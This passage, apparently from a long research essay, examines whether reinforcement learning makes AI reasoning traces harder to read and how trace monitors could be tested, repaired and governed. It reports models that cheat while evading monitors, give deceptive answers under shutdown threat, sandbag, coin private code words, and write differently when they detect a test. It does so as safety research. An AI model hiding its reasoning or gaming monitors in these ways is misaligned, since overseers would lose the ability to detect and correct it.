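r = (1 / length of y) × [ log π(y | x, z) − log( average of π(y | x, z′) over the group ) ]

The average covers every trace z′ that the model wrote for the same prompt, including z. Suppose there are two traces, and a one-token output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47. If both traces were equally vague, both probabilities would be 0.5 and the reward would be zero.

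The training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving its words new private meanings, such as using "lantern" to mean "cheat". The penalty makes this harder, although nothing in the method directly rewards plain English.

The table shows how far the method repaired their three damaged models.

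| Source of the damage | Measure | Damaged model | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for short traces | Coverage and legibility combined, from 0 to 4 | 3.48 | about 3.66 |
| Training against a monitor | Cheating solutions that a trace monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Documents describing a monitor and the threat of shutdown | Deceptive answers that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

In the first case, the score before the damage was 3.79, so the repair recovered a little over half the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Developers could therefore get much of the benefit of short traces while losing less information.

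The repair also changed what the models did. In the second case, the share of genuinely correct programs rose from 11% to 49%, mostly because the model started to write traces that led to correct code. Bakker and Anwar call this replacement, as opposed to revelation, where the model behaves as before but its trace now exposes what it is doing. A developer who wants to know whether a monitor would catch a model determined to cheat needs revelation, but the method doesn't favour revelation over replacement, or the reverse.

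Other methods teach a model to describe what influenced it. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of tasks. One task in each pair had an added hint, piece of evidence or pressure to deceive. In two of their three methods, a copy of the model with extra guidance shows the model how to explain in its trace what role the addition played. In the third, language models judge the traces and answers and supply the reward. Monitorability scores generally improved under all three.

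Fu and colleagues also found a weakness in such scores. A monitor that flags a hinted answer may have caught a case in which the hint changed nothing, because the model would have given that answer anyway. The score that OpenAI researchers use allows for this, but it is an upper limit on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor catches. Fu and colleagues derived a lower limit:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

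upper limit = min(1, d / R)

lower limit = max(0, (d + R − 1) / R)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the rates at which the model gives the hinted answer with and without the hint, and d is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present. In a made-up example, training leaves p₁ and d unchanged.

| | p₁ | p₀ | d | Upper limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 50% | 63% | 38% |
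| After training | 50% | 20% | 50% | 83% | 17% |

The monitor flags exactly as many answers as before. The upper limit rises and the lower limit falls only because the model now gives the hinted answer more often without the hint. Something similar happened in one of the real tests, which used logic puzzles with a suggested answer. After training, the score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points for a small Qwen model, while the score based on the lower limit fell by 6.22 points.

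### Why a repaired trace is weak evidence

Developers may be able to fix strange wording without losing much accuracy, since DeepSeek's language reward only slightly lowered a small model's accuracy. If fixes like this work at larger scales, people reading released models' traces may never see much drift, and a forecast that traces will stay readable could come true. But it would be a forecast about what developers do, and wouldn't show that pretraining had prevented the drift.

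Suppose that reinforcement learning alone would leave legibility at 3.9 out of 4 today, 3.6 after ten times the compute and 3.0 after a hundred times. If a developer ends each run with extra training that restores the score to 3.9, it will publish 3.9 each time. Outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a developer whose traces never became less readable, and they couldn't tell how much readability would be lost if a competitor skipped the extra training.

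Restored text may also affect the answer less than the original text did. Bakker and Anwar measured how often adding a passage of the trace changed the probability of the final answer. When they trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to write informative traces on ethical judgements, its traces grew from about 33 sentences to 61. The density of passages that affected the answer fell from 7.3% to 4.3%. The share of traces with at least one such passage rose from 15% to 18%, which is well within the margin of error.

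The same training worked better on the larger GPT-OSS-120B after that model had learned to write short traces. Under the stricter limit on changes in behaviour, the training raised the density of passages that affected the answer from 26.4% to 32.5%. Training for informative traces can therefore restore reasoning that the model uses, at least when earlier training had removed it.

All these experiments use models that researchers set up for the tests. The longer traces also take more compute to produce. Bakker and Anwar acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to seem open about its reasoning while keeping the ability to hide it. Nobody has shown that the repair lasts through another long round of training on outcome rewards.

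### Limits until a replacement exists

If neither pretraining nor repair is reliable, developers could stop before traces become useless. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues proposed a mild version in which developers would publish monitorability scores, consider them in training and deployment decisions, and perhaps go back to an earlier saved copy of a model if its scores fell during training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends publishing such tests. Korbak and colleagues warned against promising to preserve traces unconditionally, because grading the reasoning itself might one day make models much safer.

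OpenAI went further in Astra's system card, saying it would not accept more loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It didn't specify the limit, and Mowshowitz wants it to, since other developers can't match the commitment without knowing what the limit is.

Pachocki wants governments or international bodies to make safety standards mandatory for continued development, with outside auditors to check them. Until shared standards exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. In September 2026, Mowshowitz did not favour a pause, but he would support one if developers could no longer monitor models effectively while the models kept improving and misbehaving as they do now.

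A limit needs to define when traces are no longer adequate for oversight. Schulz (2025) offers a starting point in his plan for a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe to use. The developer must show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities without its trace, and that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability that depends on the trace. Better pretraining or more loops can make the first condition fail even if the text stays clear. Language drift makes the second fail only if the monitor can no longer detect those capabilities, so a company could respect such a limit while its traces became steadily harder for people to read.

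A limit would also distort later evidence. If developers withhold or retrain every model that falls below it, all released models will have acceptable scores, even those from the largest runs. The models that failed would be the most useful data for forecasting how more reinforcement learning affects traces, but outsiders would see that data only if developers published it.

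## Observations in the next training runs that would settle the question

A series of training runs that differ only in RL compute would be much better evidence than released models, which can't settle the question because developers can repair a trace or withhold a model before outsiders see it. The number and size of the runs needed depend on how readability might change with compute.

### Three curves from the same start

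Suppose a fixed judge gives a model's traces 90 out of 100 at today's level of RL compute, and let k be the number of tenfold increases after that. Three formulas with invented numbers describe what could happen next:

- Steady loss: S(k) = 90 − 5k
- Plateau: S(k) = 80 + 10 × (1/2)^k
- Sudden fall: S(k) = 90 − 40 / (1 + e^(−6(k − 2.5)))

| RL compute | Steady loss | Plateau | Sudden fall |
|---|---|---|---|
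| Today's | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 times | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| 100 times | 80 | 82.5 | 88.1 |
| 1,000 times | 75 | 81.25 | 51.9 |

Readability would decline steadily if each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute let training select about as many new odd wordings as the one before. It would level off if training made the easy changes first and the base model's habits then prevented the rest. It could fall suddenly if few odd wordings help the model much, but a great many have benefits just too small for today's runs to detect.

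Results from a single tenfold increase in compute can't show which curve readability follows. A score of 85 would fit a steady decline and a plateau equally well. A score of 90 would fit a sudden fall two tenfold increases later, but also traces that never become less readable.

Noise makes the problem worse. Suppose that results from runs with the same budget but different random seeds have a standard deviation of 2 points. To tell steady loss from a plateau, researchers can subtract the loss in the latest step from the loss in the first. The expected difference is always zero for steady loss, but for the plateau it is 2.5 points after two steps and 3.75 after three. With five runs at each budget, the standard errors of these differences are about 2.2 and 1.8. The plateau's difference is therefore 1.1 standard errors above zero after two steps, which is weak evidence, and 2.1 after three,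 which is just about usable.

The sudden fall is hard to predict. After two tenfold increases in compute, the score has dropped by only 1.9 points, or 1.5 standard errors, and with the third it falls another 36. Runs spaced this far apart also can't pinpoint the drop, which is half complete at about 316 times today's compute. Checkpoints from the largest run would narrow it down, as long as the developer changes nothing else during the run. A change like DeepSeek's doubling of R1-Zero's maximum response length could be mistaken for the sudden fall.

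### The deciding experiment

The experiment needs one base model and at least four RL budgets: C, 10C, 100C and 1,000C. Everything else stays the same:

- **Training tasks.** Each tenfold step adds new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, because repeated passes over old tasks put less pressure on the model. Researchers can set difficulty by the base model's pass rate. They should include tasks that it usually fails but sometimes solves, since drift may be greatest there.
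- **Rewards.** The reward depends only on the result. Nobody rewards plain wording, filters traces by style or lets a grader see them, and the model gets no fine-tuning on another model's traces first.
- **Test tasks.** All models attempt the same held-out tasks, which none of them can solve without a trace.
- **Scoring.** The same judges score the raw traces for legibility and coverage, without knowing which run each trace came from.

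The judges should be open models whose weights the researchers keep, because a company can change or retire a commercial model between runs. Human readers should also score a sample. If the researchers keep every raw trace, they can rescore the whole series when a better judge appears.

In their work on scaling performance, Khatri and colleagues tested design choices on an 8-billion-parameter model at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some choices made training unstable beyond that point. They then ran the best combination for 16,000 GPU-hours, fitted a curve to the first 8,000 and checked how well it predicted the rest. A readability study could do the same by fitting curves to the three smaller budgets and publishing a prediction for the largest run before anyone scores it. However, Khatri and colleagues extrapolated over only a doubling, and a prediction over a full tenfold step would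 fail if readability fell suddenly.

More compute usually produces a more accurate model, and accuracy may affect how a trace reads. Sullivan and Koller handled a similar problem by comparing each run's best saved copy, then comparing copies with about the same accuracy. A compute series can't match accuracy at every budget, but it can compare the experiment's arms at similar accuracy.

The cost is modest for a large developer. If the smallest run takes 100 GPU-hours, the largest takes 100,000, about as many as the longest runs in Khatri and colleagues' study. One series takes 111,100 GPU-hours. Five seeds in each of the four arms described below make 20 series, or 2.2 million GPU-hours, about 22 times what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is $4.4 million, less than 0.1% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

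A smaller group could train five seeds at the three lower budgets and only one at the highest, which would take 622,000 GPU-hours. The difference between a plateau and steady loss would then be only 1.5 standard errors. A series this size would also use a small model, and a frontier model might behave differently, so ideally a developer would repeat a few of the runs on one.

### Arms with a KL penalty and a cost on length

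The experiment needs all four combinations of two training choices that could change the answer, which are whether to use a KL penalty against a fixed reference model and whether to penalize each token of the trace. All four arms need the same limit on response length, set high enough that few attempts reach it. Otherwise the limit would act as a length penalty even in the arms meant to have none.

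The arm with neither addition is the cleanest test of whether outcome reward erodes readability. If its scores hold and only the arms with a length penalty decline, the pressure for short traces is the cause. The damage should then appear mainly in coverage, and developers could avoid much of it by spending more compute on longer traces.

If readability scores fall without a KL penalty and hold with one, the deciding comparison is the accuracy of the two runs. Equal accuracy would mean that developers can keep traces readable without losing accuracy. Lower accuracy with the penalty would fit Sullivan and Koller's theorem that limiting drift limits reward, as do DeepSeek's slightly worse results with a language reward. Sullivan and Koller plan to test the theorem in a later version of their paper.

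If scores fell in all four arms, that would be the worst result for the anchoring argument, because even a penalty that directly pulls the model towards the base model's language would have failed. But the penalty could also fail just because it was too weak, so the researchers should try more than one value of β.

### Further measurements

A judge's score shows that a trace has become harder to read, but not why. Four other measurements would help identify the cause, though each can mislead in a different way.

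| Measurement | Result that favours erosion | Result that favours anchoring | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| How surprising the trace is to the base model | Surprise rises with each tenfold step | Surprise stays flat or falls | A few odd tokens barely change the average |
| Whether the answer survives a paraphrase, or the removal of odd tokens | Accuracy falls more than it does after similar changes to ordinary passages | Accuracy falls no more than that | The model may ignore its trace altogether |
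| Whether a weaker model can use the trace | The weaker model gains less from traces at higher budgets | It gains about as much at every budget | Missing steps and odd wording lower the score alike |
| Whether separate runs develop the same odd words | Many odd words in every run, shared or not | Few odd words in any run | Shared words can come from the base model |

The first of these observations already has a baseline. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* reports that, as training went on, the base model assigned higher probability to the trained model's responses, while the trained model assigned lower probability to the base model's original solutions, correct or not. Training had narrowed the model's writing to a part of what the base model could already produce, as anchoring predicts. Under erosion, the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's responses would instead fall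 at larger training budgets.

To catch a small number of odd tokens, researchers should also report the share of tokens to which the base model gives a probability below a threshold such as one in a thousand. If that share started at 0.5% and doubled with each tenfold increase in compute, it would reach 4% at 1,000 times the compute. Researchers also have to keep strange text from making later strange text look normal to the base model. They could do this by rewriting everything before a passage in plain English, then measuring the probability the base model gives the passage.

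The paraphrase test needs a control in which ordinary passages are rewritten too. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly from its own traces. When another model rewrites some ordinary passages in different words, accuracy drops to 77%. When it rewrites the same number of odd passages in plain English, accuracy drops to 62%. Rewriting alone lowers accuracy by 3 points, so the other 15 points come from losing the odd wording. If accuracy had been 76% after the second rewrite, the odd wording would probably be a habit that developers could remove with little loss of accuracy. Deleting odd tokens needs the same control, because gaps in a trace can reduce accuracy too.

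An answer can also stay the same after its trace is paraphrased because the trace never affected it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) covers outcome-reward training on a range of tasks and concludes that such rewards alone don't ensure that a trace affects the answer or that a reader can check it. Researchers can test for this by swapping in the trace from a different question, as Sullivan and Koller did with their small models. If the answer stays the same, the paraphrase test is uninformative for that question. The April study also compared training with and without reasoning traces, and that comparison would be worth adding here. A model that learns a task equally well without a trace doesn't need one for that task, however clear the text is.

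The base model is the obvious choice for the weaker reader, because it still has the language the runs started from. Roytburg and colleagues think that today's differences in legibility are largely by-products of how developers train models after pretraining. This experiment uses the same post-training recipe at every budget, so any change in what the weaker reader gains would have to come from the extra compute.

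To help identify the mechanism, researchers could compare the 100 words that each run uses far more often than the base model does. If these words were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, two runs would share 0.1 words on average, so undirected drift should leave little overlap. Sixty shared words would mean that something common to both runs had produced them, either a feature of the base model or an advantage on the tasks. The paraphrase test can separate these explanations, because removing the words should reduce accuracy only if they are useful.

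Existing results are mixed. Sullivan and Koller's Llama and Gemma runs diverged, while the "Schedulers" experiments produced the same odd words from different seeds. Nobody seems to have checked which pattern becomes stronger as RL compute grows.

### How far a flat result should move a forecast

Even good experiments will shift most people's beliefs only part of the way, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Suppose someone thinks erosion and anchoring equally likely, and the first tenfold step in the cleanest arm leaves the score unchanged. If erosion is true, a flat result has a probability of 0.2. If anchoring is true, the probability is 0.7, which allows for noise and for the small early drop that a plateau would bring. The probability of erosion becomes

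(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 22%

The same calculation gives 53% for someone who started at 80%, so a convinced pessimist would still think erosion slightly more likely than not.

The 0.2 is an average over two kinds of erosion. If readability declines steadily, a flat step is very unlikely, say 0.05. If it falls suddenly at some point, there might be an even chance that the fall comes after the step just measured, which makes the probability of a flat step half of 0.7, or 0.35.

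| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of a flat first step | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 50% | 0.7 | 78% |
| Steady loss | 25% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Sudden fall | 25% | 0.35 | 19% |

A flat first step almost rules out a steady loss of readability, so nearly all the remaining risk is of a sudden fall. If the second step is also flat and the same probabilities apply, the probability of erosion falls to 11%. Using the average of 0.2 again would give 7.5%, which is too optimistic because any erosion still possible by then is almost entirely the sudden kind, which looks flat until it happens.

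Evidence from released models is much weaker. If a developer always restores readability before release, a good readability score is about as likely under erosion as under anchoring. If that probability is 0.9 for both, someone who gave each hypothesis a 50% chance before seeing the score would still do so afterward.

These likelihoods are guesses, and people who disagree about the forecast will choose different ones. Writing them down before the experiment would at least stop either side from deciding afterwards that it had expected the result.

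### The closest published work

No published study combines a fixed base model, several tenfold increases in RL compute, untouched reasoning traces and a readability score. OpenAI's tests across the o3 and GPT-5.1 training runs have the scale but measure monitorability rather than readability. DeepSeek's small experiment on language consistency tracks only one aspect of wording over training. Khatri and colleagues controlled RL compute carefully but measured performance.

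Outsiders can learn more about a run when its saved checkpoints are public. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) used public checkpoints of OLMo and GPT-OSS that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in their rewards. One test nudged the model towards switching software libraries in a coding task, and a monitor had to notice the influence in the trace. By step 1,200, the monitor's detection rate had fallen from 75% to 25% for OLMo, while for GPT-OSS it stayed between 88% and 94%.

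OLMo's seemingly alarming result may rest on few cases, because the model responded to the nudge in 22% of runs instead of 41%. If the researchers had 100 runs per copy, they would have calculated the final detection rate from 22 cases. They warn that they used few copies and small samples, and call the results illustrative. Two models that learned to cheat are also a poor guide to ordinary training.

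### OpenAI's open monitorability evaluations

In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the datasets from its monitorability test suite, leaving out tests that rely on private or restricted data (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). It also released the code for calculating g-mean² and GPT-5.4 Thinking's results on the public tests, plotted against trace length. OpenAI included sample code that runs the evaluations on made-up model outputs, but doesn't plan to maintain it. Anyone with raw traces from another model can now calculate comparable scores, though in practice those traces are mostly available only for models with open weights.

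A sudden drop in g-mean² may also be a measurement error. In the release, on a test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, the score seemed to fall late in a frontier reinforcement learning run, but Guan and colleagues traced the fall to a flaw in their own method.

For each problem, they sample the model 30 times with a hint and 30 times without. They originally kept every problem in which the hint seemed to make the target behaviour more common. If a hint has no effect and the model shows the behaviour 30% of the time either way, the two measured rates will typically differ by about 12 points by chance, and the hint will seem to work in nearly half of such problems. Late in the run the hints had almost stopped working, so most of the remaining cases were chance differences, with no sandbagging for the monitor to detect.

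OpenAI's new method splits each set of 30 samples into 18 and 12. A problem qualifies only if the effect in the larger group is at least 1.96 times its standard error, which in this example means about 30 points. The smaller group then supplies the score, provided it also shows a positive effect. A problem with no real effect passes both checks only about 1% of the time. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of problems qualified, so OpenAI now considers the score from those steps too unreliable to report.

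The correction removes a false sign of trouble but leaves no data for the later part of the run, where forecasters most want it. Tests need hints that keep working as the model improves, or they will run out of cases at the largest compute budgets. Readability scores need a similar check, since fewer tasks will require a reasoning trace.

Even a corrected g-mean² doesn't distinguish traces that lack information from traces that the monitor can't read. Running a legibility judge on the same traces, which OpenAI already has, would separate the two failures with little extra work.

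### Promises to report

OpenAI makes its clearest commitment in the same post, where it promises to report monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models "as long as CoT monitorability remains an important layer" in its safety strategy. The promise would therefore lapse if OpenAI decided to rely on something else, quite possibly because traces had become less useful. OpenAI has kept it so far. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI called preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, and according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra again included results on trace monitoring.

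The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers adopt standard tests of the clarity, coherence and faithfulness of traces and publish the results in model cards. Clarity is close to readability, but the tests are only a recommendation. Fortune (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability because other companies might go further than OpenAI in making traces harder to follow.

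According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the reporting that Korbak and colleagues asked for in 2025 into a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. The filing would help outside forecasters only if the AI Office or the company released the figures.

Pachocki has since proposed limits that would apply across companies. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, developers would agree not to cross limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements until their ability to monitor models reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to trace monitors. This would tie progress in pretraining to oversight, but neither this proposal nor the other commitments would produce a series of readability scores at increasing levels of RL compute.

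### What only developers can measure

Running the experiment on frontier models requires information that developers keep to themselves: how much RL compute each checkpoint received, its raw traces from before any repair, how often graders saw the traces by accident, how the architecture changed, and which models the developers withheld.

Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to raw traces and relevant architectural details, partly because nobody can check the other published scores without that access. Developers have reasons to refuse, since competitors could train their own models on the traces, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information. Because published scores come largely from developers' own tests, Davies and Bearman also suggest repeating their survey of what developers disclose, this time with deeper access through evaluators who work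 inside the companies or an independent verification organisation.

Their list of disclosures includes a legibility score on a standard rubric. An earlier version used the share of reasoning tokens in human language. A trace full of "lantern" and "marinade" could score well on that measure and still be hard to read, because it consists entirely of human words. They found that each of their five indicators is already reported by at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of the three companies reports all five.

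Davies and Bearman leave the choice of test to developers so that companies can use the best current method and have less chance to game the test. That works for overseeing one model at a time but makes trends hard to follow, since a change of judge can move a score by more than the gap between models. A developer that changes its test could score the previous model with both versions, much as OpenAI added results from its monitorability suite to older system cards.

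Developers also have traces from ordinary use, which may differ from those in tests. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. In OpenAI's March tests of earlier models, telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its control over its trace by up to four percentage points, according to The Decoder. If a model writes differently when it detects signs of a test, measuring readability only in tests could miss a decline in ordinary use.

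### Signals outsiders can use

The most useful public signal would be a chart of legibility and coverage for several saved copies of one model, labelled with their relative RL compute. OpenAI published relative compute for o1 and o3 without giving absolute amounts, so a company could publish such a chart without revealing its budget. OpenAI has also published the log-perplexity of its base models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objected that this covers only pretraining and so is "missing at least half the picture". The chart would add some of the missing information.

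For now, open models are the best source of evidence. If a developer releases several checkpoints from a long reinforcement learning run, along with the run's compute figures, anyone can score the traces with the same judge and repeat the paraphrase and weaker-reader tests. The evidence would be strongest if the release included a checkpoint from before any training on clean traces.

System cards are useful mainly when a company repeats the same test. Even then, a falling monitorability score is ambiguous, because pretraining, architecture and model-generated data can all lower it, as OpenAI found in its November study. A drop in legibility while coverage stayed stable would be much stronger evidence of language drift. Falling coverage with stable legibility would suggest that models were leaving out more of their reasoning, which looks like the more likely outcome on present evidence.

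Leaked and extracted traces are weaker evidence, but they can reveal a problem that averages hide. One example is METR's GPT-5 excerpt. Another, cited by Sullivan and Koller, is the illegible text that Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in the internal traces of commercial frontier models. Nobody knows how typical such examples are, because people share the strangest lines. Counting illegible passages in a random sample of traces, with the same judge for each generation of models, would be far more useful than another odd excerpt.
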